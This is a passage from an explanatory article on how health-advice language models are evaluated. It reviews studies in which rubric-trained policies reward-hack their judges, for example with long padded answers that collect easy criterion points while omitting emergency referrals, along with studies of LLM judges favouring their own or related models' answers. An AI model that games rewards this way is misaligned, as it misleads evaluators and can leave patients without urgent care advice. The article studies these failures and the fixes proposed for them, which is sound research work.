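None of these tests tracks what happens to patients. HealthBench grades one reply and the conversation ends there, so nobody finds out whether the person with chest pain read the advice to call an ambulance, believed it and called. The user also can't correct a misunderstanding or mention a medicine they had forgotten. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues state that they have no evidence about patient outcomes and that their models are not for clinical use.

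OpenAI has also compared replies without a rubric. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes a comparison in which physicians answered representative health questions without AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared their answers with those of OpenAI's models. The panel reviewed 3,500 responses in all. Using physicians avoids the errors of an automatic grader, but the panel still judged only the written answers.

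Randomised trials could go further, and OpenAI ran one of the first of an AI assistant in clinical care, according to the show notes for *Universal Medical Intelligence*, an interview with the company's head of health AI on The Cognitive Revolution. A successful trial would show only that the assistant it tested helped. To learn whether ten more points on HealthBench make patients healthier, researchers would have to give models with different scores to different groups of patients and compare their health outcomes.

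## Training on health rubrics: higher scores, worse answers

Developers also use rubrics like HealthBench's to train models, rewarding them for each criterion that a judge marks as met. Two studies in 2026 found that models trained on medical rubrics met more criteria while their answers became worse by other measures. This happened even though rewarding specific criteria looks safer than rewarding a judge's overall impression. The small assistants in the Arena-Hard experiment won high marks with invented rules, which shouldn't work on a judge that has to check whether an answer advises calling an ambulance.

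### Marking errors and gaps in the rubric

A policy can earn undeserved points when the judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't, or when the judge marks every criterion correctly but the rubric omits something important, such as whether the answer is true. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish the two.

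The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection that language models wrote. For each subject, GPT-4o-mini judged one training run and the stronger gpt-oss-120b judged another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the trained models' answers with the same rubrics. Since the answers and criteria were identical, any difference between the training judge's marks and the panel's came from the marking. To find gaps in the rubrics, the researchers had the panel compare the model's answers from before and after training twice, once with the rubric and once without.

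Their measure of marking errors is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the newly credited criteria are worth 8, 5, 4 and 3 points, and the whole panel rejects those worth 5 and 3. The rate is (5 + 3)/20, or 40%. A criterion that only two panel judges reject doesn't count as an error, so the estimate is conservative.

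| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (gpt-oss-120b) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two-thirds of the policy's new points were for things that none of the panel judges found in its answers. Any judge makes some mistakes at every stage, so the rise in this share matters more than its starting level. The share rose similarly for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

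Training still produced some real progress despite the undeserved points. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations graded by GPT-4.1, the untrained model scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316.

A conventional test of agreement with experts would have understated the difference between the judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared both judges' verdicts with experts' verdicts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 of 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science, and gpt-oss-120b had 0.80 in both, about the same as the panel's members.

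### Three kinds of marking error

GPT-5.4 described each of 53,447 errors, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into three kinds. A criterion might be, for example, "advises stopping ibuprofen and explains that it can harm the kidneys".

- In 36.0% of cases, the judge credited a criterion with several parts although the answer met only some of them. Here, the answer might advise stopping ibuprofen but give no reason.
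- In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer never stated. The answer might recommend a painkiller that is "easier on the kidneys", leaving the judge to infer the rest.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a loose match, such as a warning about the stomach.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes the same problem, which it calls "vacuous credit", in other medical training runs, and reports better results after adding explicit checks that the required information or action is present.

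Running three leading models as a panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns what rubrics tend to include. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. The weak judge's scores, by contrast, kept rising almost to the end.

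This test also showed how much the score depends on guessing the criteria. When the untrained model could read the medical rubrics, the panel scored its answers at about 0.75. The policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without seeing the rubrics.

### Judges with and without the rubric

A stronger judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. In the medical run with the strong judge, a panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

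| Rating without the rubric | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. With the weak judge, answers became about four times as long.

The rubrics encouraged this because criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than every way it could mislead someone. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. As the policy satisfied more inclusion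 criteria on a given question, its answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall.

However, the instructions for judging without a rubric favored concise answers. Judges had to rate conciseness as one of five qualities and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that training had produced. The overall rating also fell less on HealthBench conversations, from 4.64 to 4.41, and answers there grew less, to 3,444 characters.

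### How easy criteria pay for a missed emergency

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) found the same reversal but traced it to how the judge's verdicts are turned into a number. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions from RubricHub, with Doubao-mini as the judge, and repeated the training three times. They then scored the trained models on two sets of HealthBench criteria not used in training. The score on the criteria written for each conversation, which they call coverage, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. The score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which they call appropriateness, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

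One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. One criterion requires an emergency referral that isn't so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

The researchers blame the weighted sum. An answer that misses the most important criterion can make up the points by meeting several easy ones. Suppose a user writes that their father's face is drooping on one side and his speech is slurred, which are signs of a stroke. The criteria and points in this example are invented.

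| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance now | 10 | met | not met |
| Says this may be a stroke | 4 | met | met |
| Says to note when the symptoms began | 4 | met | met |
| Lists risk factors for stroke | 4 | not met | met |
| Describes the tests a hospital may run | 4 | not met | met |
| Explains what recovery involves | 4 | not met | met |
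| Score | 30 | 18/30 = 0.60 | 20/30 = 0.67 |

The long answer scores higher although it leaves out the one instruction that could save the father's life. It fails an essential criterion but meets all the others, so it keeps 67% of the points. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calls this share "failure score retention" and proposes it as a check on a rubric's weights.

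A model in training is likely to learn to trade correct decisions for easy rubric points, because a reminder about risk factors takes much less skill than a correct decision about urgency. Before training, the researchers tested this incentive by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming one more rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the change of about one point from a simple paraphrase.

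### Paying for groups of criteria

The proposed repair, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

reward = Σ (Wₖ · sₖ) ÷ Σ Wₖ

Here Wₖ is the total weight of the criteria in group k, and sₖ is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. In the stroke example, the first three criteria could form one group worth 18 points and the last three another worth 12. The short answer still scores 18/30, or 0.60. The long one gets no points for the first group, so its score drops to 12/30, or 0.40.

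ProRubric uses a language model to rewrite each group as a short description with a failure clause. For example, an answer that delays urgent care fails the group whatever else it contains. The judge sees these descriptions instead of the original list and gives one verdict per group.

To find out which part of this mattered, the researchers ran a series of controls on the 4-billion-parameter model.

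| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted more | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, mild drift penalty (0.01) | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, strong drift penalty (0.04) | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
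| Original criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, mild drift penalty (0.01) | 30.5 | 48.0 | 4,900 |

Shorter answers were hardly more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, which supports the researchers' explanation. But a judge that read the whole list and gave one overall score did as well as ProRubric. The benefit therefore seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately, and the rule that an answer must meet every criterion in a group may be unnecessary.

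The penalty for drifting from the original model is more useful than the researchers suggest. They say it restores appropriateness only by stopping the policy from learning. The strong penalty did keep the policy close to its starting point, but coverage still rose 1.8 points, while appropriateness fell 4.8. With the mild penalty, ProRubric gained 3.9 points of coverage and lost 6.1 of appropriateness. Either looks like a better trade-off than ProRubric alone, which gained 8.4 and lost 17.3, unless coverage is worth at least twice as much as appropriateness.

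In another control that supports their explanation, Mahmoud and colleagues added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With an ordinary weighted sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as with grouping. With ProRubric, it rose to 43.1. They don't count this as part of their method, because the new criterion covers almost the same thing the consensus criteria test. But it shows that a missing criterion and a bad way of adding up points can each make answers less appropriate.

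Changing how a judge's verdicts are combined into a score matters less when nobody is training a model against that score. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, varied only how they were combined, and found no consistent improvement in evaluation. A weighted sum may rank ordinary answers well enough because they weren't optimized to collect easy points.

### How far to trust the fall from 54.1 to 26.0

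DeepSeek-V4-Pro decided whether each of the trained policy's answers met the consensus criteria, and no clinician read the answers. On HealthBench's test for graders, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's macro F1 against physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On complex responses, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.57 for the physicians.

Two other judges also rated the answers less appropriate after training, but by different amounts. GPT-5.6-luna's scores for appropriateness fell from 33.7 to 14.4. Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the judge used in training, gave scores that fell from 78.0 to 69.8, and its coverage scores showed a much larger gain, from 38.1 to 55.8. A developer who checked the policy with Doubao-lite would have concluded that training greatly improved coverage and made the answers somewhat less appropriate.

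### The untrained model as a cautious baseline

ProRubric's 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. A larger model, with 8 billion parameters, also fell, from 62.5 before training to 29.5 with a weighted sum and 45.8 with ProRubric. The researchers argue that the untrained model scores well on appropriateness because it gives conservative answers that leave most requirements unmet, so its score reflects a trade-off between appropriateness and meeting the requirements.

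A model that tells every user to see a doctor will rarely get a decision badly wrong, but it won't help someone who needs to know which medicines to avoid tonight. Judges without a rubric disagreed when comparing ProRubric's medical answers with the untrained model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked ProRubric's in about two-thirds of the pairs it could decide, while GPT-5.6-luna picked the untrained model's in 80%.

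Greater coverage doesn't seem to require less appropriate answers, though. The researchers also trained the same model to imitate RubricHub's published answers, each of which was the highest-scoring of six attempts. That model scored 66.3 on appropriateness and about 35 on coverage, beating the untrained model on both and matching ProRubric on coverage. But it lost 5.7 points on a medical exam and 5.1 on a hard science test.

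ProRubric also keeps part of the original incentive, because points still add up across groups and extra material can still raise the score. Its answers are more than three times as long as the untrained model's. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) is stricter and sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails a single essential criterion, so the long answer in the stroke example would score zero. This depends on someone labelling the essential criteria correctly, and on the judge recognising advice to call an ambulance when the answer includes it.

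### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

The same method gave very different results in other subjects. Without seeing any rubric, two judges compared answers from the untrained model with answers from policies trained with a weighted sum. The table shows how often they preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
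|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judges reached opposite conclusions about the same answers. The trained policy's answers were more complete but full of repetition and extra material. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them, apparently because it gave completeness more weight than length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged redundancy separately, it passed at most 1% of the trained answers it had preferred, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained ones. So a win rate measured without a rubric still depends on the judge's taste.

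The researchers' editing test explains some of the pattern. Merely naming an item from the rubric raised scores by 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and 1.3 in writing, but not at all in science, where criteria often require a derivation. Medicine, which suffered most, also has the most criteria that a policy can satisfy with a mention.

They don't know why the trained model's WritingBench score rose from 49.2 to 64.6. Material that clutters medical advice may make a story or report richer. The judges may also just share a taste for it, which can't be ruled out because no human readers compared the texts. Training on rubrics doesn't always improve writing, though. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, a creative-writing policy's rubric reward climbed steadily while its win rate in separate comparisons fluctuated and stopped improving after a few hundred steps. *Rubric Curriculum RL* recommends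 basing rewards on comparisons between answers, because the standard then rises as the policy improves.

### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

A rubric score resembles recall, the share of wanted things that an answer contains. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add the missing half. They split an answer into sentences and define precision as the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary for meeting the rubric. Their reward combines the two:

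reward = (1 + β²) · precision · recall ÷ (β² · precision + recall)

With β set to 1, recall and precision count equally. An answer with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.3 scores 0.44, while a tighter answer with a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.7 scores 0.65, so padding no longer raises the score.

GPT-5.4 preferred the policy trained with the ordinary reward to the untrained model on only 10.6% of RubricHub's medical test questions. The new reward raised this to 68.0%, and raised the rate on HealthBench conversations from 22.1% to 74.1%. These gains are much larger than ProRubric's, but the studies used different models and judges. Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions to GPT-5.4 for judging without a rubric also emphasise accuracy and brevity, which the new reward favours too.

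Deducting points for false statements has a similar effect. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), policies that lost points for incorrect content averaged 51.5 on medical tests, while policies trained with simple yes-or-no marking averaged 49.3 despite earning higher rewards during training.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly ignore 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, without changing the criteria themselves, so that no shortcut raises the score every time. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, to check the results. Without dropout, the HealthBench Hard score given by Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score given by GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. Ignoring about half the criteria raised the average score from Claude over the last 200 of 600 steps from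 28.2% to 30.1%. But it raised the peak only from 31.2% to 31.5%, so a developer who stopped the run without dropout at the right time would have done almost as well.

### When two judges disagree during training

An October 2026 study by Michael Liu, Harrington and colleagues kept the rubrics fixed and changed the judge. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with five different judges and scored the trained models on HealthBench's English conversations. The untrained model scored 0.257, and the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339. Switching from the worst judge to the best raised the score by 0.043, about the same as the 0.039 gained by training with the worst judge.

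Averaging two judges' ratings didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced policies that scored 0.296 and 0.338 on their own, and 0.307 with their ratings averaged. The researchers then added two changes. The first uses the probabilities that a judge assigns to each rating from 1 to 5. A judge that is almost certain of a 4 gets more weight than one that is torn between 2 and 5:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + variance of the rating)

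The second change excludes from training any answer on which the judges' ratings differ by more than 1.2 points. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as the judges, the two changes together gave 0.364, the best result in the study.

The disagreements show why discarding some answers could help. One rubric required a clear statement that doctors should not override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. An answer argued that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99 out of 5, and a newer DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. Across 25,600 answers from four runs with this pair, GPT-4o-mini was the more generous judge for 99.6% of those the rule discarded. The rule therefore mostly removes overly generous scores. But it would also discard an answer when only one judge spots a real danger, and the policy would then learn nothing from that judge's warning.

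GPT-4o-mini was a training judge and also graded the final answers, but the best policy kept its lead when GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, regraded them (0.355, compared with 0.332 for the best policy with a single judge). Some of the improvement may still be luck, because small changes to the cut-off moved the score by more than the 0.025 that separates the best policy from the best single judge. In a test on 1,000 conversations with the Gemini and DeepSeek pair, a cut-off of 1.2 points gave 0.330, while 1.0 gave 0.301 and 1.4 gave 0.273.

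Scores also didn't improve on the most urgent conversations. On 132 conversations that HealthBench labels as emergencies, all seven policies for which the study gives a breakdown scored 0.011 to 0.063 below the untrained model's 0.381. These drops are small, and so is the sample. On 168 conversations that might be emergencies, depending on facts the user hadn't given, all seven improved by 0.069 to 0.182.

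## When the judge is related to the model it scores

Many benchmark scores come from a judge that rates its own answers or those of a model from the same family, as GPT-4.1 does on HealthBench. To measure self-preference, researchers have to separate it from the high scores a judge correctly gives its own good answers.

### Favouritism, quality or guesswork

If a judge prefers its own answers to a rival's on 70% of prompts, it is right as long as careful readers prefer them just as often. If readers prefer them on only 55%, the other 15 points need an explanation. Researchers therefore have people, unrelated judges or a program assess the same answers. Zheng and colleagues used people on MT-Bench. Chen and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, used three outside models as "gold" judges, which cost less than people but have their own preferences.

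In an early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 2,000 news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. When any two of the models compared their summaries, each picked its own more often than the other model picked them.

GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose along with their ability to recognise them. The researchers suspected that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledged that a correlation can't prove it. In one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference when the researchers swapped the labels naming each summary's author.

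However, rates can add up to more than 100% without favouritism. If GPT-4 correctly prefers its own summaries 70% of the time and a weak judge guesses at random, the weak judge picks its own summaries 50% of the time, and the total is 120%. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for favouritism using questions that a judge had answered badly. They measured how often the judge chose its own bad answer over a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's bad answer to the same question and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

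On MMLU questions, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time and for other models' wrong answers at nearly the same rate (within 0.3 points), so it judged poorly but showed almost no preference for its own answers. Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 points more than for other models'. Across re-runs of four earlier studies, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to this kind of poor judging. Most of the clearest remaining cases of self-preference were larger models.

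Their re-run of the news summaries reversed the original result. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries about 18 to 23 points less often than for other inferior summaries. But this result comes from only 163 summaries, and GPT-5 labeled which ones were inferior. If GPT-5 shares GPT-4's taste, the GPT-4 summaries it labeled inferior may have been unusually poor.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores ten judges gave their own selections with the scores they gave other models'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between the two, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections among the best. After adjusting for quality, the study found no significant self-preference on average, although individual judges varied a lot.

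### Twenty judges and equally good answers

Another way to separate quality from bias is to compare only answers of similar quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were at most 0.25 apart. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders:

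self-preference = share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer in both orders − baseline

The baseline uses pairs in which the judge wrote neither answer. The researchers choose one answer in advance and count how often the judge picks it in both orders. The last column below shows how often the judge picked the better answer when the scores were at least 2.5 points apart.

| Judge | Picks its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference (points) | Accuracy on clear-cut pairs |
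|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. More capable judges were not fairer. LongCat was the most accurate on clear-cut pairs and also had the strongest self-preference. Of the 13 judges with at least 80% accuracy, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points, and three were close to neutral. The quality of a model's own answers was not clearly related to its bias either. The results don't support choosing a judge by capability alone, but they don't show that capability causes self-preference.

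The equal-quality pairs are only roughly equal, because GPT-5 and Gemini differed from each other by more than 0.25 points on over half of the answers. Human experts agreed with the sorting into equal and unequal pairs in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. Subtracting the baseline corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers. Yang and colleagues say it also removes preferences for length and style, but a judge that favours long answers and also writes them will pick its own more often than the baseline, and the method will count this as self-preference. The judge still scores its own answers too generously, but because they are long, not because it recognises them as its own.

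To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues had four of the self-favouring judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these was chosen. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but by 69.9% for LongCat and by less than 20% on average for the other three. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse, and Roytburg and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning helped only sometimes.

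### Criteria that a program can check

With a rubric, the judge answers a narrow question about one response, so it never has to choose between its own response and another model's. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether this removes self-preference, using 12 models from five families (Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen3, OpenAI's models and Claude 4.5). Each model judged the responses of all 12.

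They began with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", where a program can determine whether an answer complied. An error in the model's favour is then a plain fact. Their main measure is

ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own answers ÷ average false-pass rate on unrelated models' answers

where the false-pass rate is the share of failed criteria that the judge marks as met. Dividing by the rate for unrelated models allows for judges that are lenient to everyone. Qwen3-235B's answers failed 65 instructions, and as a judge it passed 52 of them, or 80.0%. It passed 61.7% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio is 1.30.

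Eleven of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1 on IFEval, but the excess was statistically significant only for Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 27B (1.08). GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but its answers failed only 32 instructions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. The judges showed much stronger self-preference when they compared the same answers in pairs than when they scored them with rubrics.

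The largest ratios came from LiveCodeBench, where the judge must decide whether a program passes a given test. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failures and 1.9% of unrelated models', a ratio of 20. Part of the difference could arise because a strong coding model's mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues used only tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5's ratio was still 5.45. Favouritism could explain the remaining difference, but GPT-5 may also misread a problem the same way when writing a program and when judging it, and so miss its own mistake but not Claude's different one. Either way, an evaluator who used GPT-5 to grade GPT-5 would get an inflated score.

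### Effects on HealthBench scores

No program can check HealthBench's criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges, one from each family, as the reference. The table gives the ratios for some of the judges on all three benchmarks. The last column shows how many points (out of 100) a judge added to its own HealthBench score compared with the reference, after subtracting its average leniency towards all 12 models.

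| Judge | IFEval ratio | LiveCodeBench ratio | HealthBench ratio | Points added to own HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 | +0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 | −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 | +1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 | +1.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 1.17 | 0.80 | +2.6 |
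| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 | −0.2 |

GPT-5 led the next-best model by about 8 points in the reference scores, so its lead did not come from its 4.6-point bonus. But that bonus is larger than the differences between OpenAI's three latest models on the full HealthBench. As a judge, Gemma 3 4B also inflated the scores of larger models in its family, by 8.5 points for the 12B model and 5.8 for the 27B model.

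The Llama and Claude judges had ratios below 1 on HealthBench, so they made fewer lenient errors on their own answers than on those of unrelated models. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio stayed below 1 when Pombal and colleagues compared it only with models of similar quality. Claude Haiku's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13 in the same test, so its apparent strictness towards itself probably reflects which models it was compared with. Llama 4 Scout had a ratio below 1 but still added 2.6 points to its own score, because scores also depend on how often a judge is too strict and how many points each criterion carries.

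The reference probably hides some self-preference, since it includes a judge from every family. When Pombal and colleagues left the tested judge's family out of it, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and gpt-oss-120b's from 1.00 to 1.26. But no physician checked these verdicts, and a strong judge that disagrees with the majority may sometimes be right.

A regression on 211,872 verdicts estimated which criteria make self-preference worse. Compared with criteria that had no theme label, the extra odds of a lenient error on the judge's own answer were 6.5 times as high for communication, 2.2 times for emergency referrals and 2.1 times for global health. The communication estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from about 1.1 to 38. Criteria that deduct points for faults also increased self-preference, but only slightly (1.08 times). Criteria in the separate category "communication quality"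 showed no such effect, which is evidence against subjective wording as the explanation.

### Models trained on a judge's answers

A judge may also favour models that were trained on its answers, as AlpacaEval's documentation warns about GPT-4. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this and named the bias after data leakage, in which test questions end up in a model's training data.

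They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained copies of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on one teacher's answers at a time, and the teachers judged the resulting "students" against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. The leakage score is the average, over two students, of

(win rate according to its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) ÷ average win rate from both teachers

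Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. If Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20% above the two judges' average, the leakage score is 20%.

For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers and 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% with GPT-4o and Llama. The larger Qwen students showed a similar pattern. A score near zero doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama were unbiased, because the measure detects only differences between two judges. It would also be near zero if they had similar tastes and favoured the same student.

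Using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the student.

| What the student learned from | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Answers by the judge itself | 23.6% |
| Answers by a model trained on the judge's answers (same prompts) | 19.3% |
| The same, with different prompts | 22.3% |
| Answers by a close relative of the judge, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
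| Answers by a more distant relative, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |
| The judge's choices between pairs of answers (DPO) | 5.2% |

The bias therefore remained almost as strong after passing through an intermediate model. It also grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared. This makes the bias hard for outsiders to rule out, since few developers publish their training data.

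The judges were about as accurate as guessing when asked to recognise their students' answers. But a small classifier trained to match answers to one of three students was right 82.4% of the time, so the students had picked up recognisable habits. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove some of these habits while keeping the meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. Much of a judge's apparent bias towards its student may be the judge's ordinary taste, which the student learned from its teacher's writing.

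Human-labelled pairs gave a similar result. When GPT-4 was the judge, it erred in favour of its students, such as Vicuna, 17.8 percentage points more often than against them. Telling the judge about the problem and paraphrasing the answers did not help. A correction estimated from a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

### Majority votes and rotating judges

If each judge favours a different model, combining judges should help. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges from different families. When this panel judged the answers on LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 and Claude Sonnet's from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, GPT-5's fell from 1.47 to 1.10 and Qwen3-235B's from 1.30 to 1.19, but neither change was statistically significant.

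A full panel of five multiplies the judging cost by five. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, propose a cheaper method, which begins by splitting each score into parts:

score = model's average + prompt effect + answer effect + judge offset + remainder

The model's average is the mean score that all the judges would give it. The prompt effect accounts for differences in difficulty between prompts, and the answer effect accounts for chance differences between attempts. The judge offset is how far a judge's scores for that model lie above or below the panel's average, so the offsets for any one model add up to zero.

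Adding prompts averages out every source of variation in the score except the judge offset. Replacing MT-Bench's 80 questions with a similar set would typically change Claude Sonnet 4.6's average by about 0.07 points, while switching to another of the five judges would change it by about 0.65. For each of the five models tested, the choice of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a score from a single judge.

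Zhu and colleagues also used MindEval, where a model supports a simulated patient through a ten-turn mental health conversation and the judge scores it from 1 to 5. Each of the five models was both a judge and a model being scored. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every model strictly except itself.

| Model evaluated on MindEval | Average of five judges | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
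| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.43 | 4.84 | +0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.93 | 3.39 | −0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.85 | 3.31 | −0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.40 | 2.85 | −0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.48 | 1.74 | −0.74 |

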